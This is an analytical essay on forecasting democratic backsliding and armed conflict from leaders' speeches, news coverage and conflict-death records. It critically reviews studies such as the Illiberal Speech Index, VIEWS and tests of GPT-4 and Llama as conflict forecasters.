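Maerz and Schneider (2021), in *Public Discourse and Autocratization*, give a reason to expect speech to change before institutions do. They argue that if the leader of a democracy talks like an autocrat, the mismatch between speech and institutions can't last. Either the leader loses office or softens the language, or the institutions become more autocratic. They illustrated the argument with 4,506 speeches by 25 heads of government in 22 countries, using lists of words typical of democratic and autocratic rhetoric. The argument is limited as a forecast because, like the Policy Change Index, it has no deadline. It also gives no indication of whether democracy is more likely to survive or decline.

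Maerz and other researchers have since built the Illiberal Speech Index. *Illiberal language, illiberal trends*, the Australian National University's announcement of Maerz's June 2025 seminar, describes 38,557 speeches by 452 leaders in 123 countries between 1973 and 2024. *“Strongmen” Don't Redistribute* (Schafer, Maerz and colleagues, 2025) gives the same number of speeches but only 381 leaders in 120 countries, starting in 1998, so at least one description must be inaccurate.

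The scale runs from −10 for very liberal speech to 10 for very illiberal speech, and has two parts, values and power. On values, a leader who celebrates diversity scores as liberal, and one who demands that everyone follow a single culture scores as illiberal. On power, praising the courts and the press for holding the government to account counts as liberal, and calling journalists enemies of the nation counts as illiberal.

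Schafer and colleagues had software translate the speeches into English and split them into passages of up to 200 words. For the illiberal scale, they used passages on group identity, institutions or accountability. They built another scale for economic views by scoring 3,088 passages by hand and training a small model related to BERT to imitate the scores. The illiberal scale uses a similar approach. They left out UN speeches because they wanted to know what leaders tell their own citizens. This is sensible for forecasting because, as the wartime analysts who studied Goebbels realised, a leader has more to lose from misleading people at home.

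The index's creators tested whether illiberal speech is an early warning of democratic decline by matching similar cases and comparing their changes over time, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose democracy scores fall by an average of 0.08 after leaders begin to speak illiberally, and by 0.02 over the same years in similar countries where leaders don't. The estimate is the difference, 0.06. According to ANU, the results show that illiberal speech is an early warning of decline.

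This method removes permanent differences between countries and trends they share. It can't rule out that a crackdown was already under way when the leader's language changed. An average decline of 0.06 might come from small declines in most of the countries or a collapse in a few, and these call for different forecasts.

Schafer and colleagues related leaders' speeches to the strength of courts and parliaments two years later, and found both weaker under illiberal leaders. Among right-wing leaders, those who wanted to concentrate power faced judicial constraints more than 0.1 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than liberal ones did. The comparison controls for national income, growth, regime type and permanent differences between countries, which brings it closer to showing what speech adds. But it doesn't control for how strong the courts were when the leader spoke, so a leader who denounced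 judges halfway through a purge would appear to have given early warning of weaker courts.

The same study shows that the predictive value of a leader's words depends on the speaker. Leaders' stated economic views predicted later inequality in only one of four groups, right-wing illiberal leaders, under whom inequality tended to rise. The views of liberal leaders and left-wing illiberal leaders had no clear relationship with inequality.

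Illiberal speech is also too common to be a precise warning. In this study, leaders spoke illiberally in 625 of 1,918 country-years, or about a third. If serious democratic decline began in 3% of country-years, and always when the leader spoke illiberally, it would still begin in only about 9% of those years.

### Which comes first

Maerz's more recent work treats the timing as unsettled. In *Shifting words, shifting regimes*, Maerz asks whether changes in political speech come before measurable decline. In a separate project with the same title, Maerz and Rejón ask why illiberal speech and weakening institutions reinforce each other in some democracies while institutions hold in others. A forecaster needs those resilient democracies to estimate the rate of false alarms. The paper that introduces the index was not on the publication list Maerz posted in March 2026. Her research grant to study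 illiberal speech as a warning sign runs until 2028.

van der Zwet, Kern and Nai, in *Canary In The Coal Mine*, report preliminary evidence that hostile political rhetoric regularly increases several years before democracy scores drop. That describes what comes before declines, but not how often hostility rises without one. The researchers also rely on experts' ratings of political rhetoric, not on the texts themselves. An expert who rates past years and knows that a democracy later declined may remember its politicians as more hostile than they seemed at the time.

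The link may also be weak. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) compares years within the same country. Politicians were more uncivil when their country's democracy score was below its own average, but a drop of one standard deviation was associated with an increase of only 0.12 percentage points in the probability of incivility. A similar difference on a populism index was associated with an increase of 1.79 points. Democracy scores changed little over the period studied, which makes a strong relationship hard to detect. Because the speech and the scores come from the same years, the comparison can't show which changed first.

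Another difficulty is that the experts who rate a country's courts for V-Dem usually hear its leader's speeches too. If they lower their ratings because the leader threatened judges in a speech, the speech will seem to predict a decline in judicial independence even though the government has not yet done anything to the courts.

Leaders also respond to events that forecasters already know about. In Rwanda, the assassination of President Juvénal Habyarimana in April 1994 set off the genocide. If an official had spoken of mortal danger the next day, the statement would have come before most of the killing, but forecasters would already have had the assassination as a warning.

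### Speechwriters and translators

Ebner and Whitehouse's method depends on leaders unconsciously revealing their psychology through their words, so it is less reliable when a speechwriter chose those words. If a president reads out a line about the nation as one family, it may reveal more about the speechwriter, and a change of speechwriter could look like a change in the president. The researchers chose leaders who had left enough authentic formal and informal texts. The informal texts help because speechwriters are less likely to have written letters and unscripted remarks, but many of these texts may be secret while a leader is in power.

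Whether a speechwriter wrote a text matters less to a forecaster who wants to know what a government plans, because a text the president approved may still reflect policy. But such a text is a strategic statement, and the leader can use it to mislead.

Translation can create false markers of fusion. Politicians in India routinely address crowds as "brothers and sisters", so a count of family words in English translations would make many of them seem fused with their audiences. Comparing each leader's speeches with their earlier ones reduces this problem, provided the translation method stays the same.

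### Leaders who talked violently and did nothing

Ebner and Whitehouse include a comparison group of less violent authoritarians who had the chance to use systematic violence, which is an improvement on collecting only the speeches of mass killers. However, one criterion for choosing the twenty leaders was a critical role in directing or enabling political violence, which is hard to reconcile with a group meant to include leaders who used none.

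The share of violent leaders in such a sample also differs from the share in the world. Suppose a study includes ten violent leaders and ten others, and a marker appears in the speeches of eight of the violent leaders and two of the others. Within the study, 80% of the leaders with the marker were violent. The marker is four times as common among violent leaders as among the others, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. If only 5% of authoritarian leaders ever commit mass violence, the marker raises the odds from 5:95 to 20:95, so a leader with the marker has a 17% chance of committing mass violence.

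Even that figure is very uncertain because it is based on only twenty leaders. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.1 to 14, which corresponds to probabilities from 6% to 43%. At the lower end, the marker barely changes the probability.

The choice of peaceful leaders matters as much as their number. If most of them governed calm countries, the marker may only distinguish countries in crisis from countries at peace, as in the example at the start of this section. The most informative comparisons are leaders who faced a rebellion or a hostile neighbour and described their enemies as a mortal threat, but did not go on to commit a massacre. These leaders are easy to overlook because historians write less about crises that didn't end in one.

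### What a prospective study would record

To avoid this selection, researchers could follow every head of government in a fixed list of countries, starting before anyone knows which will turn violent. They would save each speech in the original language on the day the leader gave it, and note the audience, whether the leader was reading from a script and what had just happened in the country. They would log explicit threats separately from signs of fusion to test Ebner and Whitehouse's claim directly.

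Each month, the researchers would forecast each event with and without the leader's new speeches, as in the Varenian example. Both forecasts would use information about the country's situation, including recent violence, arrests and news. As a check, a language model could repeat the forecast with a speech the leader gave in a calmer year in place of the new ones. If the probability rose as much as it did with the new speeches, the model would be responding to the leader's reputation and not to anything new in them.

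BSE Focus' *Tracking Democratic Erosion in Real Time* describes a news-based model that forecasts coups and other institutional disruptions. Researchers trained it on data up to 2014 and tested it on later data, up to October 2025.

If mass killings began in 1% of leader-years, following 120 leaders for ten years would yield only about twelve cases. The study should also include more frequent events with clear thresholds, such as a court jailing an opposition leader. At the 5% annual rate used as an example earlier, the same 120 leaders would provide about six cases a year. If the method failed to predict these events, that would be a reason to doubt that it could foresee a genocide, though success wouldn't prove that it could.

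## Political crises: forecasts from news and conflict records

Conflict researchers have mostly based their forecasts on records of past violence and, more recently, on news, which reports what officials say along with what armies, courts and protesters do. Leaders' speeches are a small part of what has been written about any country at risk of a political crisis.

### Why recent violence is hard to beat

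The best-known conventional system is the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) developed with Uppsala University. Every month it forecasts deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. It combines many statistical models, some based on slow-changing facts about a country, such as its economy and political system, and others on the history of fighting there and nearby. For 2026 it forecast 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine, 7,700 in Israel and the Palestinian territories and 4,300 in Sudan, according to ReliefWeb's *AI model warns of deadliest conflict zones in 2026*.

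All of these places were already at war. *From newswire to nexus* (Croicu and von der Maase, 2025) reports that past violence accounts for up to 90% of the explanatory power of most models of how deadly a conflict will be. Conflict researchers therefore test new methods against a baseline they call "conflictology", which treats a country's last 12 months as 12 equally likely forecasts. If a country had nine months without deaths and three with 5, 20 and 200 deaths, the baseline gives a 75% chance of no deaths next month and a one in twelve chance of 200. Most entries in recent forecasting competitions couldn't beat this baseline.

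However, this baseline gives a country with 12 quiet months a 100% chance of another, so it can never predict that a war will begin. Predicting that a war will continue is much easier. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) reports that 87% of country-months have no deaths in conflicts involving a government. Suppose that 130 of 1,000 country-months are violent, that 120 of these follow another violent month and the other ten are outbreaks, and that ten quiet months follow a violent one. A program that always predicts a repeat of the previous month is right 98% of the time and identifies 92% of the violent months, but it misses all ten outbreaks.

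More elaborate methods have had the same problem. In an earlier VIEWS competition to predict changes in the number of deaths, a forecast of no change beat most of the entries on common measures, and even the sophisticated entries failed to predict outbreaks in peaceful places.

A forecast of the average number of deaths can also hide the risk of an outbreak. Hegre and colleagues give the example of a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 120. The average is 1.2 deaths, but a country where only a few deaths are possible could have the same average. For the newer competition, they therefore asked teams to forecast a full range of outcomes for each month from July 2024 to June 2025, using data up to April 2024. Thirteen teams submitted 24 entries. Some entries used only each country's own record of deaths, and in a 2024 draft of the article, Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) acknowledge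 that the design of one of these makes it unable to predict an outbreak.

Records of past violence are also uncertain. PRIO compared its forecast for Ukraine with a count of 59,600 deaths there in 2025, Polskie Radio reported before the year ended. In June 2026, Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) put the year's deaths in the war between Russia and Ukraine at 94,700 or more. Deaths in the last weeks of the year can't explain most of the difference, so the earlier count probably missed many deaths or covered less of the war. A forecaster's score can depend on which count is specified in the question, as with the two releases of US growth.

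### What newspapers add in a quiet country

While a country's record of conflict deaths stays at zero, it gives no warning, but the country's news keeps changing. In 2018 the economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh used these changes, across millions of newspaper articles, to forecast the start of conflicts. Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?*, credit them with giving warning even in countries with no earlier conflict, which a model based on past violence can't do.

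The method predates today's chatbots. Software finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same articles and treats each group as a topic. One article might be 60% about the courts and 40% about food prices. The researchers average these shares for each country and month, then train a statistical model to identify which changes tend to come before violence. A later version, which Mueller and Rauh's team entered in the VIEWS competition, combines 15 topics with the history of conflict.

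Croicu and von der Maase object that the method discards most of what the articles say. Topics depend on which words appear, not their order, so "the army attacked the rebels" and "the rebels attacked the army" look identical. A topic share also can't distinguish a minister who threatens a crackdown from one who rules it out in the same vocabulary. Language models can make these distinctions, which is the main reason to expect them to do better.

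### Forecasts from memory and from news

Nemkova and colleagues tested this on Ethiopia, Sudan, Somalia, Israel and Iran between 2020 and 2024. GPT-4 and Llama 2 predicted whether each coming month would bring escalation, de-escalation, stable conflict or peace, and estimated the number of deaths. They did this first using only their training data, and then with a summary of three months of news, a score for the tone of the coverage, a score for how hostile the reported events were, and weekly death counts for the previous 12 weeks. The table gives GPT-4's results.

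| | Ethiopia | Sudan | Somalia | Israel | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, from memory | 27% | 75% | 17% | 41% | 47% |
| Correct labels, with news and data | 27% | 73% | 14% | 38% | 34% |
| Average error in deaths, from memory | 447 | 513 | 326 | 218 | 176 |
| Average error in deaths, with news and data | 447 | 518 | 363 | 94 | 97 |

The researchers conclude that the added material significantly improved the forecasts. But GPT-4's share of correct labels didn't rise in any country, and its estimates of deaths improved only for Israel and Iran. The average F1, which gives rare labels as much weight as common ones, supports their conclusion better, since it rose in Sudan, Israel and Iran.

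The results for Sudan show why the two measures disagree. GPT-4's scores from memory are the same as it would get by giving all 59 months the same label, which would be right for 44 of them and require no foresight. With the news, it labelled 43 months correctly, but these included some with the rarer labels.

Some of the published numbers must also be wrong. GPT-4's results for Ethiopia are identical with and without the news on every measure, to four decimal places. Llama 2's results for Israel without the news are identical to GPT-4's with the news. The large improvement for Israel may therefore come from a mistake in the table.

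### When a model gives every month the same answer

Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, ran a larger test on 22 countries. The models had to predict whether deaths in the next 30 days would exceed the recent level by more than 30%. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 received only the country's name and the dates. They were compared mainly with a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, which received 11 facts about the latest 30 days of violence, such as the number of deaths and whether they were rising, but no other information about the country. Deaths exceeded the 30% threshold in 132 of the 660 test cases.

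| Forecaster | F1 (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.402 |
| Llama 3.3, country and dates only | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o, country and dates only | 0.333 |
| Always answering yes | 0.333 |
| Llama 3.3 with counts of violent events | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o with counts of violent events | 0.168 |

Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from seven countries that the English-language press covers little, including Myanmar and Somalia. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, and so missed the five escalations that occurred there. Nemkova concludes that language models classify countries as violent or peaceful instead of forecasting.

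The first part of the test doesn't fully support that conclusion. A model that knows only a country's name can hardly tell one month from the next unless it remembers what happened. A sensible forecaster in that position would give every month about the same probability, which means giving the same answer each time in a yes-or-no format. Llama's answers were still poor, because deaths rose enough in only a quarter of the cases where it always said yes. But if Nemkova had asked for probabilities, we could tell whether the models had a reasonable idea of the base rate.

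In the second part, both models also saw how many violent events the country had in each of three earlier months, and overall they did worse. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, GPT-4o had caught six of seven escalations by answering yes in 29 of 30 months, but with the counts it caught none. The counts helped a great deal in Myanmar, where GPT-4o went from answering yes every month to answering yes only five times and still caught all three escalations.

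Nemkova attributes the models' weaker forecasts to poor interpretation of the numbers, because the regression used data from the same source and did better. But the regression's data was more recent and included deaths as well as events. The experiment shows that these two models make poor use of three bare numbers, though it doesn't test how well they would forecast from news reports, which are closer to their training data.

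Both studies use models that are now old, and neither combines a language model's forecast with one from a system such as VIEWS. Tiwari and colleagues tried this combination for armed conflict, but on too few questions to show whether it helps.

### Reading the news about each pair of enemies

Croicu and von der Maase forecast the behaviour of pairs of armed opponents, such as a government and a rebel group, because countries don't fight as units. They started with 2.16 million news agency articles from 2015 to early 2023 that contained words such as "kill", "wound" or "massacre". Staff at the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) read such articles to build a database of deadly events, and they had already used 54,669 of the 2.16 million and recorded who was fighting. A small language model learned from these to recognise which conflict an article was about. It then picked out about 274,000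 articles on the 25 pairs with the most coverage.

For each pair and month, software combined the openings of selected articles into a long digest. The researchers trained a second language model to predict from the digest whether the fighting would escalate, decline, stay level or stop. To define the correct answer, they fitted a smooth curve to each pair's monthly deaths and checked whether it was rising or falling. With this method, one very deadly week doesn't count as an escalation, and a forecaster can't succeed just by noting that a war is large.

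The researchers tested the forecasts on the 15 months starting in January 2022. For the current month and one month ahead, the model scored almost twice as high as a version of the conflictology baseline on several measures. Its advantage was smaller at three months ahead and had nearly disappeared at six. Mistral 7B, a much larger language model, did worse than the baseline no matter how far ahead it forecast, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

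The comparison may overstate how much the news text improves forecasts. As Croicu and von der Maase describe it, the baseline used data from the last 12 months of the training period, which ended in 2021, while the model received each new month's news. By early 2023, the baseline's data were more than a year out of date. A fairer baseline would have used the latest death counts, though the articles would still have some advantage because UCDP's first counts take at least a few weeks to appear.

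Results for single outcomes are also more modest than "almost twice" suggests. Average precision is the share of alarms that are right, averaged over stricter and looser rules for raising one. Random alarms would score about as high as the event's frequency. One month ahead, the version with shorter digests scored 0.60 for escalation, which happened in 51% of cases, and 0.45 for decline, which happened in 33%. Croicu and von der Maase describe escalation as easier to predict, but the model beat random alarms by more on declines.

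### Social media before and after violence

Ordinary people's posts might reveal rising hostility that news agencies miss. *Predicting organized collective violence through hostile discourse in social media* (*EPJ Data Science*, 2025) tested this idea. The researchers sampled posts by place and time instead of by language or keyword, and used multilingual language models to train a classifier to recognise language typical of the period before collective violence. The classifier was more accurate than traditional machine-learning methods. The emotions it detected in posts helped it distinguish talk before violence from talk after it.

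That distinction matters because a classifier could otherwise score well by recognising grief and reports of deaths. But a forecaster also has to distinguish a town where violence is coming from one where people are equally angry but it isn't. If people in both towns post the same insults, a classifier that can separate posts written before violence from those written after it will predict violence in both.

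### Coups, term limits and courts

Most threats to political institutions cause few or no deaths, so they are hard to track by counting deaths. In *Semantic Similarity Measures in Newspaper Text*, Vassallo, Philipp and colleagues (2026), including Mueller and Rauh, look for three such threats in news from more than 170 countries: military coups, leaders who stay beyond their term limits by irregular means, and governments that weaken the courts.

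The method begins with a few example headlines for each kind of event. A language model turns each headline into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that headlines with similar meanings have similar numbers. Training the model on pairs of labelled examples moves the embeddings of "Military seizes power" and "Army overthrows government" closer together and moves both away from that of "Election held peacefully". A new headline such as "Soldiers detain president after unrest" then gets an embedding close to those of the coup headlines, although it shares no words with them. This is especially useful for identifying attacks on the courts, which BSE Focus notes have no standard vocabulary.

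The researchers combine the headline scores by country and month to get a list of suspected events, which people check before adding them to the record. This step is the nowcast that the researchers trained on data up to 2014 and tested on later years. A separate model then uses the corrected record to forecast the risk of each kind of event over the next 12 months.

Vassallo (2026), in *Forecasting and Nowcasting with Text as Data*, reports the accuracy of these forecasts from January 2010 to March 2025. At each date, the model used only earlier data.

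| Event in the next 12 months | Ranking score | Ranking score, "hard" cases | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Irregular extension of a leader's term | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| Weakening of the courts | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.22 |

The ranking score is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen month before an event than to a randomly chosen month with no event ahead. Guessing scores 0.5. "Hard cases" probably means countries without a recent event, as in Mueller and Rauh's work on conflict. If so, the model forecasts coups about as well in countries without a recent one, where a model based only on past coups would have little information to use.

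An average precision of 0.11 means that most alarms about coups were false, as expected for a rare event. The forecasts could still be useful, because if 2% of months came within a year before a coup, random alarms would score only 0.02.

The results give little support to Vassallo's suggestion that the three kinds of event may share a common cause, a general fragility of institutions. When the model also learned from the other two kinds of event, its average precision on coups stayed at 0.11 and its ranking score rose by only 0.01. Average precision rose to 0.29 when the target was any of the three events, but that target is more common and therefore easier to predict.

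These scores also don't measure how much the headlines contributed, because the forecasting model combines text with each country's history, V-Dem's expert ratings of its institutions and World Bank economic data. Vassallo's charts for Mali and Belarus show the risk estimated from text beside the full model's estimate, but the accuracy figures are for the full model.

Headlines resembled coup reports slightly more before coups took place, and much more afterwards. The early rise could come from reports of plots, mutinies or troop movements. Such signals can only get so strong, because a president who reads about a plot can arrest the plotters. The warning would then be scored as a false alarm even though the danger was real.

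### When nobody reports it

Any system that reads news depends on what journalists cover. Nemkova compared the number of English-language articles about conflict in each country with the number of violent events and protests there. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per event and Israel had 63.9, more than 200 times as many. Croicu and von der Maase avoided the problem by choosing the 25 most reported pairs of opponents, so their results may not apply to wars that get little news coverage.

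Thin news coverage also distorts the scores. UCDP compiles its record of deaths mostly from news agency reports, and news models use the same kind of report. If soldiers kill villagers in a region with no journalists, the model gets no warning and UCDP may never record the deaths, in which case the model's forecast of a quiet month counts as correct.

Censorship has a similar effect, but it can change just before a crisis. A government that plans a crackdown may first close newspapers or cut off the internet. A model that counts hostile articles could then estimate that tension is falling. A sudden drop in the number of articles might be a warning, as silence was from the government that normally made threats. But newspapers also publish less when their correspondents move to a bigger war elsewhere. Local-language reporting would help distinguish the two explanations, but English-language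 collections contain very little of it.

Another problem is that many articles in a monthly digest report violence that has already taken place. A model that reads "forty dead in market bombing" and predicts more fighting is still forecasting from past violence. It may get the information sooner than the official database does, which is valuable, but it hasn't found a sign of danger that came before the violence. Croicu and von der Maase's longer digests, which included more background reporting around each deadly event, did slightly better than the shorter ones at three of the four distances. That is the best evidence in their study that the reporting helps prediction beyond what the death count provides.

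### Are officials' words doing any of the work?

None of these studies separates what officials said from the rest of the news. Nemkova and colleagues gave the models a single summary of all the coverage. Topic shares and headline scores mix quotations with everything else. Croicu and von der Maase think their search for words about killing probably excluded many statements by group leaders, along with reports of negotiations, so their model may have used almost none of them.

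A language model could make the separation by marking every quotation from a person with power over the event. Researchers could then make the with-and-without comparison described earlier by removing only those quotations from the news. They would need to watch for sentences such as "the president threatened to send in the army", which report a statement without quoting it. If these stayed in the version without quotations, researchers would underestimate how much the officials' words contribute to the forecast.
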